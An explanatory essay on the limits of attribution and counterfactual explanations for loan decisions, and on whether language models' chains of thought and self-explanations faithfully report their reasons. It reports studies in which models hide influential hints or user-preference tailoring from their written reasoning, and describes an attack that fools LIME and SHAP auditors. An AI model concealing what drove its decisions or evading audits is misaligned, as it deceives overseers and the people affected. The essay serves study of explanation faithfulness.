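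Suppose a lender's score depends only on the amount of debt. An applicant owes £20,000 and scores 30, and the baseline is someone with no debt, who scores 50. A complete method must attribute −20 to debt, whatever the score does in between. In one model, the score falls by a point per £1,000. In another, it falls to 20 at £15,000 and then rises to 30 at £20,000. Paying off £2,000 would raise the applicant's score to 32 under the first model and lower it to 26 under the second. The attribution is the same in both, so the applicant can't learn from it whether paying off debt would raise or lower the score.

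Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any number of features. They imagine a user who wants to tell two kinds of model apart, such as those whose output rises with a feature near the applicant's value and those whose output falls. The user may apply any rule, provided that it relies only on the attributions. Call the rule's lowest probability of being right about a model of the first kind its specificity, and its lowest probability of being right about a model of the second kind its sensitivity. Then

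$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Guessing by coin toss also achieves 1. The same limit applies when a user wants to know whether changing a feature slightly from the applicant's value would affect the output at all. So a positive attribution doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't show that the feature makes no difference.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value, with at least part of the baseline outside that range. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and follow joined straight segments elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. The fictional lender's three yes/no features don't meet the first assumption.

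The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may produce better-behaved models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and used the attributions to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, so their failures are probably not confined to the worst case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

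The result does not apply in some situations. If the model is linear, every common method recovers its behaviour exactly. If the question is about an extremely small change, the plain gradient answers it. Anyone who can run the model can also answer the question directly by trying the change. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials have over a 90% chance of detecting such an effect. For ten features changing together, this takes roughly 20,000 trials, which is slow but reliable.

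### Whether the limits have eased

Later theory has mostly clarified the conditions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other cases, beyond what the decision itself rules out. The paper proves that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. For practically any finite list of other applicants and any set of outcomes for them, some tree produces those outcomes and still has the same SHAP values for the original applicant. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

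SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth is limited and the recipient knows the limit. A tree that makes at most three checks in a row can give only eight different outputs, so fitting one set of facts restricts what it can do elsewhere. A lender could make its explanations more informative by limiting its tree's depth and publishing the limit. Günther and colleagues stress that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that being informative isn't enough. Like Rudin's, their remedy involves choosing a simpler model.

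Attribution is also difficult when two features are correlated, because equally accurate models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. If the lender retrains and the new model relies on the other feature, a faithful ranking has to change. A ranking that never changes is wrong about one of the models, and a ranking that leaves the two features tied is incomplete. An applicant could therefore get the same score from two versions of a model but receive the reasons in a different order.

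Treating such features as one group avoids part of the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one correlated group, but obtains a positive result for groups. The fictional applicant's debt and postcode together get −40 against the baseline that scores 50, so nobody has to decide how to split the extra penalty between them. But a regulator who wants to know whether the lender used the postcode needs the split.

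### Different methods, different answers

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen conflicting results. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

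Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a network trained on COMPAS data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their 11 top-ranked words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when both scored patches of a picture, while integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the plain gradient had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

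Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. A plain gradient describes small changes to the applicant's own data, while integrated gradients describe the whole distance from a baseline, so both can be right. But practitioners often have no sound way to handle a conflict. In a separate exercise, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree. This would remove the disagreement, but both methods could still mislead the applicant.

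### A biased model that looks innocent

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest company can exploit how these methods work. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, and many of those look unlike real ones. For example, adding random noise to a yes/no field can produce a value of 0.37. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such inputs and built a combined model around it:

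$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is a biased model that makes the real decisions, and $\psi$ is a harmless one that mainly answers the explanation program.

On COMPAS data, $f$ decided purely by race. On records of 1,000 German loan applicants, it decided purely by gender, while $\psi$ used the size of the loan payments relative to income. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every defendant in the test data and for 91% of the loan applicants. The attack worked somewhat less well on SHAP, moving the sensitive feature out of first place for 84% of defendants and 85% of loan applicants.

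The combined model built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased one for every test case, but the one built to fool SHAP matched it on only 80% of the loan applicants. A company using the SHAP version would have had to give up some of its intended discrimination to hide the rest. The attack also requires a detector that can tell altered inputs from real ones, so it would fail at the fictional lender, where every altered application is one that somebody could submit. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but the basic weakness remains wherever a company can recognise an auditor's test cases.

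### When the explainer has something to hide

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the explanation to be good, from adversarial ones. A developer looking for a bug is in a cooperative setting, while a lender and an applicant it has refused are in an adversarial one, because the lender has a reason to make its decision look impossible to contest.

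Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's output has no single true reason that could settle such a dispute. The lender picks the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and it can defend such a wide range of choices that it could favour itself without faking anything. In one of their examples, which has two groups of people, restricting the reference data to one group moves almost the whole attribution from one feature to another. In another, two models agree on 94% of their predictions on a diabetes dataset, but SHAP gives quite different explanations for a prediction they share.

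Bordt and colleagues argue that an independent examiner trying to catch this would have to run the model to check the explanations, and that an examiner who can run the model would do better to test it directly for discrimination and ignore the explanations.

Their argument is persuasive as long as the lender makes the choices. A regulator could remove some of those choices by prescribing one method and one baseline for every lender, and an examiner could then check the attributions by recomputing them. A lender could still choose, among equally accurate models, the one with the most convenient attributions. The point about examiners is harder to answer, but it doesn't help an applicant, who has only the letter. For the applicant, an attribution from the lender is a statement by the other side in a dispute.

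### Attribution for language models

With a language model, the features are usually pieces of the prompt. If a lender gave the model a 20-sentence application, an exact Shapley calculation over sentences would require 2²⁰ (about a million) versions of the text, most of which would read oddly because of the missing sentences.

Randomness is another obstacle, since a language model might refuse an application in one run and approve it in the next. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out that the guarantees behind Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. They show that whether these guarantees hold for a language model depends on how the software does the calculation. The lender could explain the probability of refusal instead of a single answer, but estimating that probability may take many runs if the model writes out its reasoning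 first.

*TokenShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed by calculating exact values for a simpler stand-in, which looks for similar passages in the source text. It improved the accuracy of attribution by 11–23% on two benchmarks. The values help to find the passage that supports a statement, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the language model to write it, because they were calculated for the stand-in. Researchers have also begun to apply SHAP to features inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) reported finding no earlier work that systematically checked SHAP's rankings of these features against interventions. Attribution for language models therefore still has the earlier difficulties, along with a new one, randomness.

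### What the numbers establish about the refusal

The first set of Shapley values was +20 for income, −22.5 for debt and −17.5 for postcode. These values support the claim that the three differences account for the whole 20-point gap between the applicant and someone who has none of the three features.

A non-zero exact Shapley value for the postcode also proves that the model uses it, because the value can differ from zero only if changing the postcode changes the score for at least one mixture of the applicant's data and the baseline's. That alone would show a regulator that the lender's process breaks its own policy. This isn't true of every version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work showing that a version that accounts for correlations between features can give a large attribution to a feature the model ignores. With integrated gradients, a non-zero number might reflect only how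 the network treats fractional applications. With any of these methods, the model may use the postcode even when its attribution is zero, as the comparison with local applicants showed.

The numbers don't show how the score would change if an input changed. Clearing the debt would add 30 points, not 22.5. Reading the numbers this way is a more serious mistake with the postcode. A lender might argue that the postcode lowered the score by 17.5 points, and that adding those back gives only 47.5, so the applicant would have been refused anyway. But running the model with a different postcode gives a score of 55, which is an approval.

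## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, as shown by running the model again with that change. For example, a rerun with a different postcode might show that a refused applicant would have got the loan there. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving these explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000.

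### Finding the closest approval

Training adjusts a network's weights, but Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Let $x$ be the applicant's data, $x'$ an altered version, $f$ the model, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance. They look for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises changing the data. In practice, a program finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$.

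For the fictional loan, let $f$ be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let the distance be the number of changed features. Leaving the application unchanged gives an objective value of $\lambda$, because the outcome is still wrong. Clearing the debt gives a score of 60, and moving to another postcode gives 55. Either change alone gets an approval with an objective value of 1, so the two tie for the lowest value once $\lambda$ exceeds 1. Making both changes gives an objective value of 2. Making both and also dropping to a low income still gets an approval, but the objective value rises to 3 and the extra change would be poor advice.

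The distance measure therefore determines which explanation comes out on top. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature $k$ from its own median in the data. A change counts for less if people vary a lot on that feature. The measure also tends to change only a few features, which keeps explanations short.

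Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a network that predicts law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With plain squared distance, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4 to change the prediction, although the students in the example had averages between 2.4 and 3.7. With the measure they suggested, the earlier grades stayed the same. The explanations for White students changed only the exam score, while those for Black students also changed the student's race to White, which revealed that the network used race. The network used race for the White students too, but their explanations did not show this. They warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

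The suggested measure usually fails for yes/no features, because the median absolute deviation is zero whenever most people share one value. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, use the standard deviation in such cases. Suppose half of all loan applicants have high debt and a fifth live in high-default postcodes. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.4, so clearing the debt counts as a change of 1/0.5 = 2 and moving counts as a change of 1/0.4 = 2.5. The closest counterfactual is therefore about debt, but it would be about the postcode if the proportions were reversed.

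One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in a job, while another's might make $10,000 equivalent. Neither figure depends on which change would be easier for the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) makes the same criticism. Measuring the money, time or effort each change takes would make more sense, but these differ from person to person.

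Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals could inform people without explaining the model's inner workings, because they describe how a decision depends on facts outside the model, not how the model calculates it. Even their small law-school network had 941 weights, and they doubted that anyone could convey the logic of a much larger one to a layperson. Counterfactuals also disclose little about the model or other people's data. Wachter and colleagues expected them to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later. For example, someone who learns that their income mattered can check whether the lender has the right figure.

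### Two true letters

The lender could send the refused applicant either of these sentences:

> You would have got the loan without the high debt.

> You would have got the loan with the same debt in a different postcode.

Both sentences are true and equally short. The sentence about debt gives the applicant something to act on, and it reads as a justification because most people expect lenders to care about debt. The sentence about the postcode reveals a reason that the lender's own policy forbids. A lender free to choose will probably send the one about debt, and nothing in that letter would make the applicant suspicious.

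Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A lender tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. It doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan if she had identified as male. The lender had said that it preferred explanations with fewer changes, so it broke its own rule by withholding the second explanation. Hinns and colleagues define *cherry-picking* as giving any explanation other than the one that ranks first under the provider's rule.

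The fictional lender might fall outside this definition because its two explanations tie under "fewest changes first". Hinns and colleagues require a fixed rule for breaking ties, but a lender could choose one that favours debt. A provider can also look at all the candidates, pick a favourite and then announce a sensible-looking rule that ranks it first.

Hinns and colleagues tested how easily an auditor could detect cherry-picked explanations. On an income dataset, a provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to minimise the number of changes. An auditor with the full code and the stated procedure would have found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight of the first 100 would have revealed the deception. Randomness in the search makes detection even harder. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the search that avoided sensitive features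 changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted search. They conclude that fixing the procedure in advance is a better safeguard than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. This would be easy for the fictional lender, which has only two short ones to give. It is harder with hundreds of features because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, enough counterfactuals would reveal the model that the company wanted to keep secret. A regulator could require less by having lenders check whether changing a forbidden feature alone would have reversed each refusal. The fictional lender would need one extra run of its model per applicant.

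### From explanation to advice

*Recourse* is a person's ability to get a better outcome by changing something about their situation. Advice about recourse can require different content from an explanation of a past decision. Barocas and colleagues note that advice should concentrate on what is easiest to change, while someone who wants to know whether a refusal was fair may most need to know what they cannot change. Advice about debt could lead the applicant to think that the refusal was entirely within their control.

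*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proves that even a simple weighted sum can leave some people with no recourse, meaning that no change they can make would reverse the decision. Suppose a lender gives one point for each of three things an applicant can change, subtracts two points for something they can't, and requires three points for approval. Anyone with the unchangeable feature can score at most one point.

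Other changes are possible but cause further changes. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender scores income and time in the current job, and tells a refused applicant by letter to earn more. If they move to a better-paid job, their time in the job falls to zero and the lender may refuse them again. If they wait for a pay rise, they may need a smaller increase than the letter stated, because their time in the job grows meanwhile. The fictional applicant has a similar problem if moving house means accepting a lower-paid job, which would make their score 35 instead of 55.

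*Causal recourse* methods try to predict such side effects by modelling how features influence one another. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that recourse cannot be guaranteed without the full causal model, although knowing only which features affect which can make success likely. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out because they considered accurate causal models very hard to build, and unnecessary for someone checking their data for errors. If the lender has recorded the debt wrongly, correcting the entry changes nothing else about the applicant. This reasoning supports using counterfactuals as explanations, but it offers little help to an applicant who is about to move house.

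People may also read more into the advice than it supports. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who assumes the advice will still apply when she is two years older, which can be false for a complex model. Getting partway to the target can also backfire, and overshooting it may not help. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who stays too long could end up no better off.

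### After the model changes

Lenders often retrain their models before an applicant has had time to act on advice. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested whether counterfactuals remain valid after such changes. They generated counterfactuals for networks trained on four datasets, then replaced the networks in eight ways. On a breast-cancer dataset, 96% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid after small changes to the weights, but only 50% did after retraining on the same data from different random starting weights. Across the four datasets, that kind of retraining altered fewer than 5% of the networks' ordinary predictions. Counterfactuals are more fragile because the closest one lies just beyond the boundary between outcomes, so a small shift in the boundary can invalidate it.

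More robust methods recommend larger changes. RobX, the most reliable method that Kostrzewa and Zięba tested, moves the counterfactual towards a past case that the model approves by a safe margin. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals survived in every test, but its stricter version also required the largest changes. A loan applicant might have to pay off much more debt than the current model requires. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for changes that work across many models that fit the data almost equally well. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) repairs old counterfactuals after each update, which is little help to someone who has already followed the old advice.

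Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that screens software engineers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active, many may use a tool that fakes activity. Activity then no longer indicates skill, and the next model ignores it. Advising applicants to get a master's degree is safer because studying for one makes people better engineers.

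The same could happen with the postcode. Suppose everyone with a high income and high debt in a high-default postcode gives a relative's address elsewhere. This doesn't make them more likely to repay, but a model retrained on the new records can no longer tell them apart from people who really live elsewhere. Like the network trained without a postcode column, it refuses everyone with that income and debt if more than a fifth of them live in high-default postcodes. That includes people who used to get loans with their real addresses.

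König and colleagues therefore favour advice that makes people better qualified, not advice that merely changes the prediction. A counterfactual explanation is the closest $x'$ that the model approves. Their preferred method looks for the cheapest action $a$ that satisfies

$$P(\text{qualified} \mid x, \text{do}(a)) \ge t$$

where $\text{do}(a)$ means carrying out the action and $t$ is the required probability of success. In their experiments, this advice stayed valid under a wide range of conditions. It requires causal knowledge, however, which a lender may not have.

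Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender promise by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a set time. This seems the fairest option for advice about debt, because only the lender can decide when to retrain the model. A lender would be less willing to make such a promise about a change of address, which people can fake.

### Language models that edit their own inputs

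A language model can write a counterfactual itself, without a separate search. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to change the label, and then classified the edited version. The two tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive and whether one statement followed from another.

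The *flip rate* is the share of edits that changed the model's answer. The researchers also measured how many edits fell within passages people had marked as evidence for the original label. The table shows results for the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over three ways of prompting.

| Task | Family | Flip rate, smallest to largest | Edits within human-marked evidence, smallest to largest |
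|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LLaMA-3 | 4.2% to 89.3% | 33.4% to 50.0% |
| Film reviews | Qwen-2.5 | 12.4% to 87.3% | 29.8% to 58.5% |
| Statements | LLaMA-3 | 19.8% to 88.5% | 25.7% to 50.5% |
| Statements | Qwen-2.5 | 51.4% to 93.6% | 34.1% to 49.8% |

Each doubling in model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate, the share of edits that changed the model's answer. Larger models also edited more of the evidence that people had marked, but still made about half of their edits elsewhere. Asking a model to list the words behind its answer and then edit only those usually increased the overlap with the evidence people had marked. It did not reliably increase the flip rate, which fell from 94.0% to 82.9% for the largest Qwen model on film reviews.

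A successful flip shows that something in the edit mattered to the model, but not which part. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a model rewrites a review that calls a film "dull, predictable" and unengaging so that it calls the film engaging, enjoyable and surprising. The label flips, but the edit replaced every criticism at once, and any one of them might have been enough for the original label. The flip also doesn't show that the model knows how it decides. Any competent writer can turn a negative review into a positive one, and a larger model may simply be a better writer. Checking how often one model's edits flip another model's answers would help to separate writing skill from self-knowledge.

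Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a harder test in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They gave seven models short descriptions of people or houses, covering every combination of a few features, so they could find the smallest change that would flip each answer. When asked simply for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time but changed far more than necessary. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest possible change, it usually changed too little, and only about 40% of its edits worked.

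The best models available now are much stronger than these and may well do better, but the researchers found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at this task. They suggest that training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

A separate conversation is also important for testing counterfactual explanations. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked models to rewrite maths problems so that their own answers would change to a target number. When the models solved the rewritten problems in a new conversation, most reached the target less than 10% of the time. They reached it much more often when the original request was still visible, probably because it contained the target number.

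Suppose the fictional lender used a language model that explained the refusal by writing a new application without the high debt and with a different postcode. Running the model on the new application would give an approval, so the edit would count as a success. But either change alone would have been enough, and an applicant who followed the edit might pay off the debt and also move house unnecessarily. The lender could prevent this by undoing each change in turn and running the model again. It would then find both shorter explanations and again have to choose which to send.

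## Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

A language model can also explain a decision in ordinary words, either in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, or in a *self-explanation*, a statement of its reasons that it usually writes afterwards. People tend to read both as accounts of why the model made its decision, but only the chain of thought can have influenced the answer.

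### Reasons written before and after the answer

Suppose the fictional lender replaces its network with a language model that reads applications as text. The model writes, "Income is high, but so is debt, and many borrowers in this postcode default. Refuse." It then writes the applicant a letter: "We refused your application because of your high debt."

Language models write text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. The sentence about the postcode was part of the input when the model produced the word "Refuse". The lender can test whether the sentence mattered by deleting it and running the model again from that point. But very little of the computation behind each word appears in the text, so the written reasoning may omit something important. The reasoning may also have had no effect, if the model would have refused whatever it had written first.

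The model wrote the letter after refusing the loan, so the letter cannot have influenced the refusal. It could still be accurate, just as a person can accurately explain a decision they made yesterday. But the model's training text contains many respectable reasons for refusing a loan, so the model could write a convincing letter without using any information about what caused this refusal.

### Experiments from 2023 to 2025

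In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors showed that a chain of thought can omit what decided the answer. According to *Lie to Me*, they added misleading features to prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. These features included a suggested answer from a supposed expert and a pattern in the position of the correct options. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that the features could change the models' answers without any matching change in the stated reasoning.

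Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning instead of the question. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an assistant model with 175 billion weights. Most of its chains of thought were three to six sentences long, and the researchers cut each one after every sentence and asked for an answer at that point. The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions.

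The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find what percentage of everyone has at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The written reasoning clearly affected this answer, but reasoning that affects an answer can still leave out another cause, as Zaman and Srivastava found with planted cues.

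Two other tests examined why reasoning improved accuracy. In one, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy. This suggests that the model wasn't just using the extra computation that longer text allows for something it didn't write down. In the other, paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the improvement probably didn't depend on information hidden in the exact wording.

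Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. Reasoning was also less faithful on easier addition problems. This is probably because a model depends less on its written reasoning when it can answer without it. That is a concern for the lender, because a decision based on three facts is easy, and a capable model might reach it before writing any reasoning.

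By 2025, developers were training *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared them with ordinary models. Each prompt began with easy questions that had a black square beside the correct answer, then asked a harder question with the square beside an answer that might be wrong. When the square changed a model's answer, the best ordinary model mentioned the square 3% of the time. Three reasoning models mentioned it 17%, 25% and 35% of the time.

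Yanda Chen and co-authors at Anthropic ran a broader test that year in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* reports that they inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the models probably didn't omit it for lack of space. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

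### Newer reasoning models

*Lie to Me* repeated the six-hint test in March 2026 on 12 models with publicly available weights. The models acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Across all the models, it was 53.9% for hints that invite a model to agree with somebody's opinion, the kind most like a branch manager's remark on a loan application.

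The best of these rates is far above the 2025 figures, but such percentages depend partly on how the responses are classified. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 points.

In the same test, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Lie to Me* suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an applicant who receives only the letter may not learn about a factor that the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

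*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a sentence, such as "I should avoid Lincoln", into a model's chain of thought and measured how often the model disclosed it. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 1.0% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and the much larger Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. When it was plausible, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it in 35.3% of cases. A regulator investigating the fictional lender should therefore ask for the chain of thought as well as the letter.

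Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. A model that works as an agent also fetches emails, files and search results with software tools, and the hint may be there instead. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with hints in both places. In one scenario, a model gives advice on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt contains evidence of the user's politics. The evidence is either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and it is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the user's views.

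The researchers looked at answers that matched the user's preference and checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded this less often when the evidence came through a tool rather than in a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and also less often when it had to infer the preference. The models could usually read the evidence, since all 11 that took a separate test identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between message and tool by at most 7 points.

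The exact rates are uncertain because a second judge model found more recorded decisions for every model, but the pattern was the same. The lender's model would probably be less likely to record that it followed the branch manager's opinion if it fetched that opinion from an email than if the opinion were in the application. The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI also found in late 2026 that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down.

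### Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation that misses some causes can still be informative. Mayne and colleagues measured how informative models' explanations are with the simulatability test described earlier, in which a second model predicts the first one's answers with and without its explanation. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five models, including four of the 18, made the predictions.

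Without explanations, the predictors were right 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model they were predicting. For each of the 18 models, explanations helped on average, raising the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and removing 11.0% to 36.5% of their errors.

Part of this gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors, which too often predicted that a changed record would change the answer. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of cases without an explanation and 20.4% with one. Stronger predictors made this mistake less often and gained less from explanations, which raised accuracy by 4.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 11.9 points for Qwen3-32B. The benefit therefore depends on the predictor as well as the content of the explanation.

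It is more revealing to compare a model's explanations of its own answers with explanations that models from other families wrote for the same answers. The table shows the share of prediction errors that each kind of explanation removed.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
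| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were consistently better, but another model's explanations provided about 88% to 95% of the same benefit. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require special knowledge of the model that made the decision. It may come from sensible remarks about the subject, or from similarities in how models with similar training data weigh evidence.

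Larger models did not always explain themselves better. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of errors removed rose steadily from 11.0% for the smallest model to 35.6% for the largest. But the best result came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 33.8%. Mayne and colleagues conclude that very weak models explain themselves poorly, but size stops mattering much beyond a modest level of ability. Giving models more time to reason also made little difference.

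For the Qwen models, the researchers could compare self-explanations with full chains of thought. The self-explanations were more useful to the predictors, although they averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. This is compatible with the hint experiments, because a long chain of thought is more likely to mention a hint, while a short explanation makes it easier to see which considerations the model prioritizes.

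Some results were much worse than the averages. On moral dilemmas, explanations removed only 6.0% of errors, and those from Gemma 3 12B made predictions substantially worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, killing the four men.

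Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading it. About 6% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The predictors might have gotten some of these answers wrong without the explanation too. On the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when the changed feature was education or occupation than when it was race, sex or age. That is mildly reassuring for lending, although the models in these tests had no obvious reason to hide anything.

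### Training a model to mention what mattered

Ordinary training does not check whether a model's explanation matches the cause of its decision. Cheah and colleagues built a training method that does, and tested it on the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

The researchers ran each model on a question with and without an insertion and recorded whether the decision changed. Some insertions were single words, such as "secretly" in the question about Jordan's late night at the office. Others were hints, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The model then received the altered question along with its decision and wrote 16 explanations. Each explanation scored 1 point if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Training made the higher-scoring explanations more likely. Half of the insertions in the data had changed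 the decision, so a model that always or never mentioned them would score only half the points.

For inserted words, the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. Even at 0.536, about 23 in every 100 explanations would still omit an insertion that mattered or mention one that didn't, if the two errors were equally common.

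The paper reports correlations of 0.664 and 0.607 for hints about somebody's opinion, and of up to 0.691 on question sets that the models had not trained on. It gives the same three figures for a different training method, so some of them may be misprints.

Another method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this for inserted words, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552. But when asked to explain a decision, the same models often wrote that the word had no effect. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, so a developer may have to train both.

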